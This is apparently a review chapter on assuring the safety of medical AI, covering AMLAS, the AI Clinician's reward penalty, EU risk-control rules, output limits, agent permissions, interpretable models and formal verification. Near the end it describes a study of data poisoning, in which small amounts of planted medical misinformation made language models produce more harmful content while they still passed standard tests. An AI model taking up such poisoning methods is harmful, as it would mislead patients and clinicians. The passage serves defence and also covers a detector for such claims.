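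The prototype also shows a score for agreement between techniques that estimate which parts of an image influenced the model. Hagiwara and colleagues propose treating disagreement as a warning. On 40 images of moles and melanomas, the regions that two techniques highlighted had an average overlap of 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers count 0.4 or less as low agreement. Given the reported mean and variance, more than four-fifths of the images must score below 0.4, so the warning would appear on most images and clinicians would soon ignore it. The example used to illustrate the warning scored 0.363, well above the average. Another pair of techniques, which rank visual concepts, agreed better, at 0.70 on a different measure, and might give a more useful signal.

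No clinicians took part in the test. Hagiwara and colleagues also acknowledge that several techniques can agree while reflecting the same error in the model.

### From system hazards to data

When a model learns from examples, developers have to express a safety requirement through the data they collect, the tests they run and the system around the model, because they cannot simply program it in. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a six-stage method for doing this, designed by researchers at the University of York.

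The developers start with the hazards of the whole system and decide how much the model must do to control them. If an independent clinician also reads every scan, the model may need to do less. They then turn the model's share of that work into measurable requirements for performance and for robustness, which means performing well when inputs differ somewhat from the training data.

They then set requirements for the data under four headings:

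- *Relevance*: the images should come from the types of X-ray machine that the hospitals use.
- *Completeness*: data for a model that predicts survival in liver failure should cover the whole expected range of bilirubin, a substance that builds up in the blood when the liver fails.
- *Accuracy*: the labels should be right. In one study of retinal images, a model made 30% fewer errors when three specialists settled their disagreements than when the majority decided each label.
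- *Balance*: the groups that matter should be well represented. Google DeepMind trained a model for predicting kidney injury on data in which 93.6% of patients were male.

In the fourth stage, developers train candidate models and choose one. Other people then test it on data the developers have not seen. In the last stage, engineers install the model in the wider system, check that their earlier assumptions hold there, and plan how the system should respond to the errors they expect.

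In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) derive three requirements for a self-driving car's stop-sign detector from the car's braking distance, the camera's frame rate and other factors. The detector must find a stop sign in 95% of frames taken within 80 metres of it, report a sign that does not exist in fewer than 1% of frames, and place a real sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. They then combine the three into one score, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. But a model could reach a good combined score while doing badly on one of the three, so they require developers to show that a model with that score meets all of them. Testing each requirement separately would be more direct.

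Some medical companies have worked less systematically. Laher, Brackstone and colleagues (2022), in *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*, held workshops with two companies, one making a breast-screening tool and the other a tool for predicting which patients would need unplanned care. Neither explicitly derived the model's requirements from the hazards of the whole system. Both inferred safety mostly from performance figures, such as an AUROC above 0.80 at the second company. An AUROC does not show which patients a model misses or what happens to them. Two companies are a small sample, and practice may have changed since 2022. NHS Digital's later guidance recommends involving clinicians in four of the six stages.

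AMLAS has two main drawbacks. It requires a lot of documentation. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies it to emergency braking in cars, reports 34 items of evidence. It also assumes that an earlier analysis has correctly identified the system's safety requirements. Hagiwara and colleagues rate its coverage of human-AI interaction as minimal. This is a little harsh, since under the York guidance, developers should consider automation bias when they decide how much to demand of the model. But AMLAS has no procedure for discovering such problems, so developers would benefit from running an analysis like STPA first.

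### The AI Clinician

*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) applies the principles of AMLAS to the AI Clinician, a research system for treating sepsis in intensive care. The system recommends doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure.

The AI Clinician learned from records of how clinicians had treated past patients. It used reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm looks for the actions that lead to the highest total reward. The reward was positive if the patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care and negative if the patient had died. A dangerous dose therefore brought no separate penalty if the patient survived.

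Clinical experts helped define four hazardous scenarios, covering too little and too much of each treatment. The definitions use two measurements, both in millimetres of mercury. Mean arterial pressure (MAP) is the average blood pressure in the arteries. Central venous pressure (CVP), measured in a large vein near the heart, is a rough guide to whether the patient has enough fluid.

| Scenario | Patient's condition | Unsafe decision | How often clinicians made it |
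|---|---|---|---|
| A | MAP below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 15,630 of 29,089 (53.7%) |
| B | MAP above 95 | Vasopressor above 0.65 µg per kg of body weight a minute | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
| C | MAP 55 or less and CVP 5 or less | No fluid | 356 of 661 (about 54%) |
| D | MAP 75 or more, CVP 15 or more, and over 10 litres of accumulated fluid | More than 240 mL of fluid an hour | 3,517 of 9,409 (37.4%) |

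The records contained 984,269 decision points. The original model chose fewer unsafe actions than the clinicians in scenarios A, B and D, while the difference in C was not statistically significant. The significance test treated decisions as independent, although many concerned the same patient, so the results are probably less certain than they appear.

Festor and colleagues then retrained the model with a penalty of 30 points for each unsafe decision. They found by trial and error that this was enough to change its choices. Leaving aside how the algorithm weights earlier and later rewards, the total for each patient became:

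$$\text{total reward} = \text{survival reward} - 30 \times \text{number of unsafe decisions}$$

The next table compares the results. The *policy value* is the estimated average reward from following a given way of choosing treatments.

| | Unsafe decisions | Share of all decision points | Estimated policy value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21,489 | 2.18% | 0 |
| Original model | 20,079 | 2.04% | 99.5 |
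| Retrained model | 18,929 | 1.92% | 90 |

The retrained model made 12% fewer unsafe choices than the clinicians, but the original model already had about half of that improvement. The penalty itself removed 1,150 unsafe choices, or 5.7%.

Festor and colleagues explain that the fall in policy value from 99.5 to 90 was to be expected, because the new reward subtracts points that the old one did not. The fall therefore does not mean that more patients would die, but the two figures also cannot support the conclusion that retraining did not hurt performance. Both values are also estimates from old records, and nobody treated a patient on the model's advice.

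A penalty lowers the score of an unsafe choice but does not forbid it, so the model can still make that choice if the expected gain in survival is worth more than 30 points. A hard limit on the model's actions would have blocked all 18,929 unsafe choices, but that would be an improvement only if the four definitions were right.

That is uncertain. Medicine has no agreed thresholds for low and high blood pressure in these patients, so experts had to choose them, though Festor and colleagues repeated the comparison over a range of blood pressures. The team calls CVP a poor measure of a patient's fluid and used it because the database had nothing better. Clinicians themselves made the "unsafe" choice in more than half of the cases in scenario A, most often with patients who were otherwise less ill, and may have decided to tolerate the low pressure. Some dying patients probably remained in the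 data despite efforts to exclude them. In scenario B, a patient with bleeding around the brain may need unusually high blood pressure.

Because the data were retrospective, the researchers could not ask the clinicians for their reasons or see how a patient would have done on another dose. They also left out known dangers, such as giving fluid rapidly to someone with heart failure. Separate tests with clinicians are needed to find out whether doctors would notice and reject the model's remaining unsafe advice.

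Even so, the study provided definitions that other doctors can dispute and a count of the unsafe choices that remain, rather than a general assurance about safety. It also applied AMLAS to reinforcement learning, although the York researchers had designed it mainly for models that learn from labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) has since extended the method to cover reinforcement learning.

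### Hazards that nobody listed

A hazard analysis can only address hazards that somebody has thought of. Paige's prostate software already had regulatory approval when NHS hospitals began using it. Paterson and colleagues report that a hazard nobody had identified at the design stage emerged during deployment. The software could correctly label a slide as suspicious but mark too little of the tissue on its map. Such a slide counts as a success by the usual measure of accuracy, but a pathologist who trusted the map could overlook part of the cancer.

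Jia and colleagues consider it practically impossible to foresee every condition under which a product will be used, because hospitals work differently. Hospitals can still use such products. Oxford University Hospitals' *Study shows AI can be safely deployed in NHS prostate cancer diagnosis* (2026) reports a favourable result from the same project, in which hospitals validated the software before using it and monitored it afterwards.

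General-purpose models are much harder to analyse. Paige's software receives one kind of image and produces a few kinds of output, whereas people can ask a chatbot about any symptom, drug or test result, in any words, and may act on the answer without consulting anyone. When the intended use is this open-ended, the analysis has no clear starting point. Paterson and colleagues say that AMLAS is primarily for traditional machine learning and not for large language models. Hawkins and colleagues think it is very hard to write a credible set of concrete requirements, let alone a complete one, even for the narrower systems AMLAS was designed for.

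One reply is to search more widely. The National Academies describe a method in which developers divide the conditions of use into a catalogue of scenarios, including deliberate attacks, and specify the data and accuracy needed for each. They also suggest having several teams write requirements independently, since close agreement would be a sign that the requirements are sound. Agreement would be weaker evidence if the teams had similar training and therefore the same blind spots. STPA can help because it starts from losses, which are few even when their causes are too many to list. For example, a team can work out the main ways a chatbot's answer might delay emergency care, even though it can't list every question the chatbot will receive. Hagiwara and colleagues concede that no hazard analysis can guarantee completeness, but then go too far by stating that their scenarios cover all the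 relevant failures between clinician and software.

Developers can also learn from incidents, as Varshney and Alemzadeh did with the FDA's reports on surgical robots. The National Academies want developers to do this continuously, by detecting new situations, collecting data on them and retraining the system. But incident data often arrive only after someone has been hurt, and they don't include harms that nobody recognises.

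Developers can also design a system to act cautiously in situations they did not foresee. A self-driving car that detects an unfamiliar object can slow down and keep its distance, and a medical model could pass an unfamiliar case to a doctor. This works only if the system recognises that the object or case is unfamiliar. The National Academies explain that a model learns to represent only the features that were useful in training, so a new disease that differs in some other respect may look like a known one. Developers can test a detector on unfamiliar cases they have collected, but before release they cannot know whether those cases resemble the ones it will encounter in use.

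These measures work better together than alone, but even together they leave the list of possible harms incomplete. With a general-purpose model, the most useful step is probably to analyse each product built on it separately and keep the intended use narrow. A hospital that restricts a chatbot to explaining discharge instructions can examine that use in some depth, while the developer of a chatbot that answers any medical question has to rely far more on safety margins and on noticing harm early.

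## Removing a hazard before guarding against it

For each hazard on its list, a team can change the design so that the hazard no longer exists, add something that protects patients from it, or tell users to be careful. Standards and laws for medical devices require manufacturers to consider these options in that order.

### The order of risk controls

ISO 14971 lists inherently safe design and manufacture as the first option for controlling risk. If a risk remains, manufacturers should add protective measures, such as an alarm or an automatic cut-off. Safety information and, where appropriate, training come last.

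The order reflects how much each control depends on people. Once designers have removed a hazard, nobody at the hospital has to do anything to stay safe from it. An alarm works only if someone hears it and responds, and a warning only if someone has read it and remembers it at the right moment.

European law makes the order binding. Annex I of *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), requires manufacturers first to "eliminate or reduce risks as far as possible through safe design and manufacture". They must then take protective measures against risks they cannot eliminate, and finally inform users and, where appropriate, train them. Manufacturers do not have to reduce a risk if doing so would worsen the balance of benefit and risk. Without this limit, the surest way to comply would be to remove any hazardous function, even one that helps patients.

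The EU AI Act, a 2024 law covering AI in all sectors, has a similar rule. The European Commission's *Article 9* gives the rule's text as of July 2026. Providers (those who develop a system or put it on the market) must eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". They must also add controls for risks they cannot eliminate, and give information and, where appropriate, training to the organisations that use the system. The MDR explicitly puts these steps in order of priority, while Article 9 only implies an order. The Commission's first draft in 2021 used the MDR's stricter phrase, "as far as possible". The difference should matter little for medical devices, because the MDR also applies to them.

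Article 9 also requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds they have defined beforehand. Providers therefore cannot choose a pass mark to fit their results.

Under both laws, eliminating a risk and reducing it through design are the same step. Retraining a model to miss fewer tumours therefore counts as safe design, even though the model can still miss one. The penalty that Festor and colleagues added to the AI Clinician also made unsafe doses rarer without ruling any out. Removing a hazard is more demanding because the changed system must be unable to cause the harm in that way.

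### When the EU rules take effect

The MDR has applied since May 2021. The AI Act's main obligations for high-risk systems do not apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. Technical standards and the national authorities meant to enforce the rules were both late.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to limit overlaps between the Act and laws on particular products |
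| 2 December 2027 | Obligations begin for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Obligations begin for high-risk AI in regulated products, including medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

An AI medical device is high-risk under the EU AI Act if the EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR) requires an independent body to assess it. Most AI for diagnosis, monitoring or treatment is high-risk, according to *Navigating convergence and divergence between the EU MDR and EU AI Act* (Chakraborty and Setty, 2026).

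Products already on the market before the August 2028 date are generally exempt from the Act until their manufacturer makes a significant change to the design. This gives manufacturers a reason not to redesign an old product to remove a hazard, since doing so may bring it under the Act. The MDR's duty to reduce risks should limit this effect, since it applies whether or not they redesign the product.

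To limit overlaps, the Commission must identify requirements of the Act that it can relax because a product law already protects people equally well. Article 9 is one of the requirements it may relax, and the MDR's order of controls is at least as strict as Article 9's.

In December 2025 the European Commission made a separate proposal that would go further. It would simplify the MDR and the parallel regulation on in vitro diagnostic devices, which test samples such as blood. It would also move both regulations to a different section of the AI Act's list of product laws, so most of the Act would no longer apply directly to medical devices. *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices*, an analysis by the law firm Hogan Lovells, explains that the Commission would instead update the device regulations' safety requirements to take account of the Act.

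EU institutions had already argued about this move while negotiating the 2026 regulation. Medical Device Network reported that the European Parliament supported it by a large majority on 26 March. The Council, which represents the member states, wanted to keep both sets of rules for devices, and its position prevailed, according to the industry association MedTech Europe. The final text moved machinery to the other section and left medical devices where they were.

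The December 2025 proposal is not yet law, and Parliament and the Council have yet to agree on a final text. In June 2026, several governments supported a single framework for AI devices, though some wanted to add to the proposed powers for setting AI requirements (the Council of the EU's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026)). Parliament's health committee has since approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's text (RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*). Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that Parliament would vote in December. The Council adopted its position on 8 December 2026.

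TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing organisations, criticised the Council's position the same day in *Medizinprodukte* for reducing independent checks and weakening safety requirements for AI. Its members earn money from such checks, but the concern about AI requirements is reasonable. The order of risk controls would still apply after the change because it is in the MDR. The Act's more specific rules, such as those on training data and record-keeping, would protect patients only as far as the Commission wrote equivalents into device law.

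### Narrowing the intended use

Neither law explains how to remove a hazard from a system that learned its behaviour from data. Developers have four main ways to do it: narrowing the intended use, limiting what the system can output or do, changing what the model predicts, and choosing a model that people can interpret.

IDx-DR is a well-known example of a device with a narrow intended use. It detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina's blood vessels that is caused by diabetes and can lead to blindness. Staff at a primary care clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software gives a result. When the FDA authorised it in April 2018, it was the first device allowed to make a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image.

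The authorised use was limited to adults aged 22 or over who had diabetes but no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and whose eyes were photographed with one model of camera. It excluded pregnant women, because retinopathy can worsen quickly during pregnancy, and people with persistent vision loss or previous laser treatment of the retina. If the images were good enough, the software reported either that the patient had more than mild retinopathy and should see an eye specialist, or that the patient did not and should be tested again in 12 months. It did not recommend treatments or look for other eye diseases.

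Michael Abràmoff and colleagues reported the main trial in 2018, in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. They enrolled 900 people at ten clinics. An independent reading centre diagnosed 852 of them from more detailed images, and the software gave a result for 819 of those. It detected 173 of the 198 people with more than mild retinopathy, a sensitivity of 87.4%, and correctly cleared 556 of the 621 others, a specificity of 89.5%. Adjusting for how they recruited patients changed the figures to 87.2% and 90.7%. Both exceeded the targets set before the trial, 85% and 82.5%. The independent diagnosis was important because the software's maker paid for the trial and Abràmoff had founded the company. The figures apply to the 2018 software and can't be used to judge what such systems can do now.

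The narrow use removed some hazards. For example, the software cannot recommend the wrong treatment because it never recommends treatment. The designers also had to study only one camera and a limited group of patients, which made a trial of this size informative. The hazard of missed disease remained, since 25 people with retinopathy were told they did not need a specialist.

But clinics may ignore the limits. A restriction stated only in the instructions is safety information, the weakest control in the order. It becomes part of the design when the software enforces it, for example by rejecting files from other cameras or by requiring staff to enter the patient's age before it will analyse an image. Some restrictions are hard to enforce this way. A rule excluding pregnant patients, for example, can fail because a patient may not know that she is pregnant.

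Narrowing a product's use also leaves some needs for others to meet. The people IDx-DR excludes still need an eye examination, and a patient with glaucoma may take a negative result to mean that their eyes are healthy. Excluding difficult cases makes the product safer, but it makes health care safer only if those patients can get care elsewhere.

The AI Act gives developers a reason to limit what their software does. Chakraborty and Setty discuss software that listens to a consultation and writes notes. In their reading, it is high-risk if it affects how staff interpret or prioritise medical information, but can be exempt if it only transcribes speech word for word. A transcript saves the doctor less time than a summary, so the safer product may be harder to sell.

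### Limiting outputs and actions

A developer can also keep a system's use the same but restrict what the system can do. Chakraborty and Setty distinguish among systems that predict, such as a wearable device that warns of high blood pressure, systems that recommend a next step, and systems that act without a person, such as an insulin pump that adjusts the dose according to glucose readings. Limits are most useful for the last group, because no one may have time to catch a mistake.

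Suppose a model *h* calculates an hourly insulin dose from a patient's readings *x*, and a separate limiter controls what the pump delivers:

$$\text{dose delivered} = \min(h(x),\ d_{max})$$

If *d<sub>max</sub>* is 4 units (an invented figure), the pump cannot deliver 40 units in an hour, whatever the model calculates. The limiter is a few lines of code or a simple circuit, so engineers can check it without understanding the model. It must be separate from the model, as the beam cut-off added to the Therac-25 was separate from the software that had failed.

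Choosing the limit is harder than building the limiter. A limit of 4 units an hour still allows 96 units a day, so the pump also needs a daily limit. The limits must also suit the patient, because an amount that one adult needs could kill a small child. An upper limit does not protect a patient who receives too little insulin, which can also be fatal. Designers cannot solve this with a fixed minimum, because the right dose for someone with low blood sugar is often zero. The limiter removes the hazard of a massive overdose, but other safeguards are needed for smaller errors.

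AI agents carry out tasks in several steps using other software, and restricting their access is the equivalent of limiting a dose. If a hospital uses an agent to summarise patients' records and gives it an account that can only read them, the agent cannot delete an allergy from a record. Instructing the agent never to change a record is much weaker, because the model can fail to follow the instruction. The hospital also has to block the agent from sending data elsewhere, since an agent that can only read records could still leak them. Neither restriction prevents the agent from leaving the allergy out of its summary.

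If an agent needs to do more than read, the hospital can limit it to actions that staff can undo. The agent could book a blood test, which a nurse can cancel, but it could not start an infusion. It could prepare an infusion order for a clinician to sign, although the hospital would then be relying on the clinician as a safeguard instead of removing the hazard.

The team should call an action reversible only if its effect on the patient can be undone. Staff can rebook a scan that an agent cancelled by mistake, but a tumour may have grown in the meantime. Blocking an action can also be dangerous. Most of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found in AI advice were omissions, so a hospital that forbids an agent to order anything urgent needs someone else to place those orders.

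Output limits are much less useful for diagnosis than for dosing. A limiter can block a dose that would be wrong for every patient, but a wrong diagnosis is usually one that would have been correct for another patient. For example, the answer "benign" is right for most biopsy slides and dangerous for a few, and the developer cannot forbid it without making the software useless.

### Changing what the model predicts

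Sometimes the hazard is in the task the developer gave the model. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues described such a case in 2019 in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. US health systems used a commercial algorithm to select patients for programmes that gave people with serious health needs extra help, such as more nursing time and easier appointments. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more.

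Obermeyer and colleagues examined the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large teaching hospital. Patients in the top 3% qualified for the programme automatically. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to qualify. The algorithm did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. The researchers estimated that correcting the gap in illness would raise the proportion of automatically qualifying patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

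Even if the algorithm had predicted every patient's costs perfectly, it would have ranked people with poor access to care too low. Hospitals could have warned doctors about the problem or asked them to review the scores, but changing the target dealt with its cause. The researchers trained their own models on the same data to compare targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic illnesses. The researchers then worked with the manufacturer on a target that combined cost with health. On national data, it reduced the excess of chronic illness among Black patients at the same score by 84%.

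The new target was better but still imperfect, because a chronic illness counts only if a doctor has recorded it, and people who rarely see a doctor have fewer illnesses on record than they really have. The first version of Epic's sepsis model had a related fault, because its developers had dated sepsis partly from what clinicians ordered. In both cases the developers used something that was easy to find in hospital records in place of what they cared about. A hazard analysis should therefore identify who could be ill without the target showing it. Developers should do this before training, because an accuracy test that uses the same target cannot reveal the error.

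### Using a model people can read

In the 1990s, a US research project trained several kinds of model to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate, with an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple statistical method. Another model consisted of written rules, one of which was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying.

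Asthma actually makes pneumonia more dangerous. But hospitals knew this and often sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The rule described the records accurately, but a hospital that used it to decide whom to send home would have withheld the treatment that made it true. The neural network had learned from the same data and had probably picked up the same pattern, along with others nobody knew about. The researchers decided the network was too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression instead.

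Rich Caruana, who had trained the neural network, returned to the problem with colleagues in 2015, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. They used a generalised additive model, which calculates the risk of death *p* as a sum of separate terms:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \cdots + f_n(x_n) + \text{terms for pairs of inputs}$$

Each *x* is a fact about the patient, such as age or whether they have asthma, and each *f* is a curve that the model learns from the data. A doctor can look at the curve for age and see how much each year adds to the risk. The terms for pairs cover facts that affect the risk in combination. If the term for asthma were −0.7, asthma would roughly halve the predicted odds of dying, because *e*<sup>−0.7</sup> is about 0.5. A doctor reading the model would notice this at once.

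On data from about 14,000 patients, the additive model had an AUROC of 0.858. A random forest, a much less readable method that combines many decision trees, had 0.846, so using the readable model did not reduce performance here. The asthma effect appeared again, and the model also predicted lower risk for people with heart disease or a history of chest pain, probably because they too had received faster care.

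The developers can then correct the term by hand. Setting it to zero would still understate the risk, because it treats asthma as irrelevant, so a doctor might choose a positive value instead. The right value cannot be estimated from the records, because they contain few patients with asthma who went without intensive treatment. Removing asthma from the data before training would be worse, because the model might learn the same pattern from related facts, such as inhaler use, where it would be harder to see.

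Reading a model helps only if the reader recognises its mistakes. Doctors noticed the asthma rule because they already knew it was wrong. If the model had learned an equally misleading pattern about something medicine does not understand well, they might have taken it for a discovery.

### Can an opaque model be inherently safe?

Varshney and Alemzadeh count readable models as a form of inherently safe design for machine learning. Some people go further and argue that an opaque model, one whose parameters do not show people how it will respond to a new case, cannot be inherently safe at all. The argument runs as follows:

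1. Inherently safe design removes hazards from a system.
2. To remove a hazard, designers have to know which behaviour of the system causes it.
3. An opaque model has more possible behaviours than anyone can list or test.
4. Some of those behaviours may therefore be hazards that the designers do not know about and cannot remove.
5. So designers cannot make an opaque model inherently safe.

The third premise is true for images. The number of possible greyscale scans of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels with 256 shades has more than 2.4 million digits. Caruana's additive model also has far too many possible inputs to list, but a doctor can inspect it without listing them. Looking at each curve separately is enough to find the most that any one fact about a patient can add to the risk, apart from its effects in the pair terms. Most neural networks have no comparable structure that would allow this.

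The fourth step shows only that designers cannot know whether an opaque model is free of hazards. The model might be free of them by luck, but this makes little practical difference because a manufacturer has to provide evidence of safety.

Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for readable models in 2019, in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead*. Many developers keep an opaque model and add a second method to explain its answers. Rudin objects that such an explanation cannot be completely faithful, because if it matched the model in every case, it could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about one case in ten. Heat maps show which parts of an image influenced the answer, but not how the network used them. In Rudin's example, the heat map for the label "husky" looks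 much like the heat map for the label "flute" on the same picture.

Rudin also argues that people usually don't have to give up accuracy to get a readable model. When the inputs are meaningful facts, such as age or blood pressure, many models tend to fit the data about equally well, and at least one of them is likely to be simple. The pneumonia results support this. Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should use an opaque model when a readable one performs as well. The rule is modest because it does not require hospitals to accept less accurate diagnoses.

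The rule has less effect on medical imaging, where individual pixels mean nothing and neural networks perform best. Rudin points to networks that justify an answer by showing that part of an image resembles part of a known example. A doctor can judge whether the two parts look alike, but a neural network still determines what counts as a resemblance, so these models are only partly readable.

Alex John London defended opaque models the same year in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still do not fully understand how lithium treats bipolar disorder. Plausible theories have also led doctors to adopt treatments that turned out not to work. London concludes that hospitals should ask for strong evidence that a system is accurate in a particular use, rather than an explanation of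 how it works, and should restrict the system to that use.

This is a good argument against demanding explanations for everything, but the comparison with drugs is imperfect. Aspirin has the same chemistry in every hospital, while Epic's sepsis model performed very differently from one hospital to another. The asthma case is a more serious objection. Patients with asthma did die less often, so a test on records from the same hospitals would have confirmed the model's predictions. A trial in which the model decided who went home might have exposed the problem, but only by putting patients in danger, whereas someone found it safely by reading the rule.

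Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam agree with Rudin that explanations added to opaque models are unreliable, but their conclusion is closer to London's. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainability in artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), they point out that a heat map highlighting part of a lung on a chest X-ray does not show whether the model responded to signs of pneumonia or to something irrelevant in the same place. Doctors tend to assume that it responded to what they would have looked for. The low agreement between explanation techniques that Hagiwara and colleagues measured is further reason for doubt. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend thorough testing in different settings and warn against treating an explanation as a substitute.

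Even a readable model may not help the person using it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked members of the public to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Participants who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its answers but worse at noticing when it made a large mistake about an unusual apartment, possibly because they had too much information to take in. Doctors might do better. The pneumonia case also differed in that experts studied the model before any hospital relied on it. Readability probably helps more in a design review than in a busy clinic.

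The second premise is the weakest, and none of these replies challenges it. Designers can sometimes remove a hazard without knowing which behaviour of the model would cause it. The insulin limiter prevents a dose of 40 units whether the model's error comes from a faulty sensor or a strange pattern in the training data. Similarly, an agent without permission to change records cannot delete an allergy, even if nobody can say why it would try. So a product can be inherently safe against a particular hazard even though the model inside it is opaque.

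This works when the hazard has to pass through something the designers control, such as a pump or a user account. It does not work for a missed tumour, because "no tumour" is also the correct output for many scans. For predictions from records, readable models often perform as well as opaque ones, so developers should have to justify using an opaque one. For images, developers usually cannot remove the hazard of a wrong answer by any of these methods, so they have to rely on protective measures.

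### What a formal proof would need

*Formal verification* could, in principle, establish what testing cannot. Engineers write a specification, a precise statement of what a system must or must not do, and prove that the system satisfies it for every possible input. Because such a proof doesn't require anyone to list the cases, it would answer the third premise of the argument against opaque models.

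In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues proved safety properties of neural networks developed for a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. They examined 45 networks, each with 300 artificial neurons. One property they proved was that when another aircraft is nearby, directly ahead and approaching, the network never advises that the aircraft is clear of conflict. They could prove this without understanding how the networks worked, but they needed a specification. Engineers were able to write one because the inputs were quantities such as distance, angle and speed, and a collision is easy to define in those terms.

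A comparable specification for a chest X-ray would be that the software must flag any image that shows a tumour. To prove that the software meets it, engineers would need a mathematical definition of the pixel patterns that show a tumour. Nobody has one, and anyone who did could use it to find tumours without training a model. Better proof techniques would not help, because engineers cannot state precisely what they need to prove.

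Researchers can prove something weaker, which is that small changes to an image *x* do not change the model's answer:

$$\text{if } |x'_k - x_k| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every pixel } k, \text{ then } h(x') = h(x)$$

Here *x′* is the altered image and *ε* is the largest change allowed to any pixel. Such a proof rules out the kind of attack that made a model label a school bus an ostrich, but only for that image and for changes up to that size. If the model is wrong about the original image, the proof guarantees that it is also wrong about every altered version within that limit.

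Treatment is easier to specify than diagnosis because doses and blood pressures are already numbers. But doctors disagree about which numbers are harmful, as Festor and colleagues found when they had to define an unsafe dose for the AI Clinician. A proof would show that the software follows the chosen definition, even for patients it does not fit.

Proof is most useful for the simple parts around the model. In *Safety-Assured Development of the GPCA Infusion Pump Software* (2011), BaekGyu Kim and colleagues verified the design of software for a pump that lets patients give themselves painkillers. The pump's requirements can be exact, such as giving no extra dose while an alarm is active. Engineers could likewise prove that an insulin pump's limiter never allows more than 4 units an hour, but a clinician would still have to decide whether that limit is right for the patient.

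## What a foundation model contributes to safety and what it cannot

Many medical AI products run on a foundation model that another company trained. According to the FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), developers typically do not create these models for a single product or intend them as medical devices. A company that builds a medical product on one of these models can change only part of what makes the model safe or dangerous, because the developer has already chosen the training data and trained the model to refuse some requests. The builder may train it further on medical examples, connect it to clinical sources and check its answers before a patient or doctor sees them.

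### Training data

Developers can reduce some hazards by choosing what a model learns from. They can leave out websites that sell false cures, for example, or add medical guidelines in languages that the rest of the data covers poorly. But the FDA notes that training datasets are often so large that their developers typically cannot know everything in them.

This makes it possible for someone to plant false material where developers are likely to collect it, which is called data poisoning. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Nature Medicine, January 2025), Daniel Alber and colleagues measured how little false material is needed. They replaced a small share of a public training dataset with medical misinformation, trained language models on it, and had clinicians judge the output without knowing which model had written it. In one test, a model whose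 training data contained 0.001% vaccine misinformation produced 4.8% more harmful content than one trained on the original data.

The poisoned models scored about as well as the others on standard tests of medical knowledge, so a builder who relied on those tests would not have noticed the poisoning. The models had at most 4 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models, and the same share of false text might affect a larger model differently.

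Alber and colleagues also built a check that works on a model's answers. It uses a knowledge graph, a database of medical relationships such as "metformin treats type 2 diabetes". A program extracts the medical claims from an answer and looks for each one in the graph. If a claim has no match, the program flags the answer. It caught 91.9% of the harmful passages. The team also reports an F1 score of 85.7%, which combines the share of harmful passages caught (*R*) with the share of flags that are right (*P*):

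$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Solving for *P* gives about 80%, so roughly one flag in five was a false alarm. The proportion of false alarms would be higher in ordinary use, where harmful answers are rarer than in the test.

A builder can check a model's claims against a knowledge graph without seeing the training data, and this check catches false claims whether they come from an attack or an accident. But it can't detect advice that the model left out. A claim may also match the graph and still be wrong for the patient. For example, metformin treats type 2 diabetes, but doctors should not give it to someone with severe kidney failure.

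### Safety training

After a model has learned from its main dataset, developers train it to respond safely to dangerous requests. Clinicians can write or correct example answers for the model to imitate, and help set the criteria for scoring its answers.

Early medical models had little safety training. In 2024 Tessa Han and colleagues published *MedSafetyBench*, a set of 1,800 harmful medical requests with safe responses, based on the American Medical Association's nine principles of medical ethics. The medical models they tested complied with harmful requests more readily than general-purpose models did. Further training on half of the examples made the medical models safer without reducing their medical performance.

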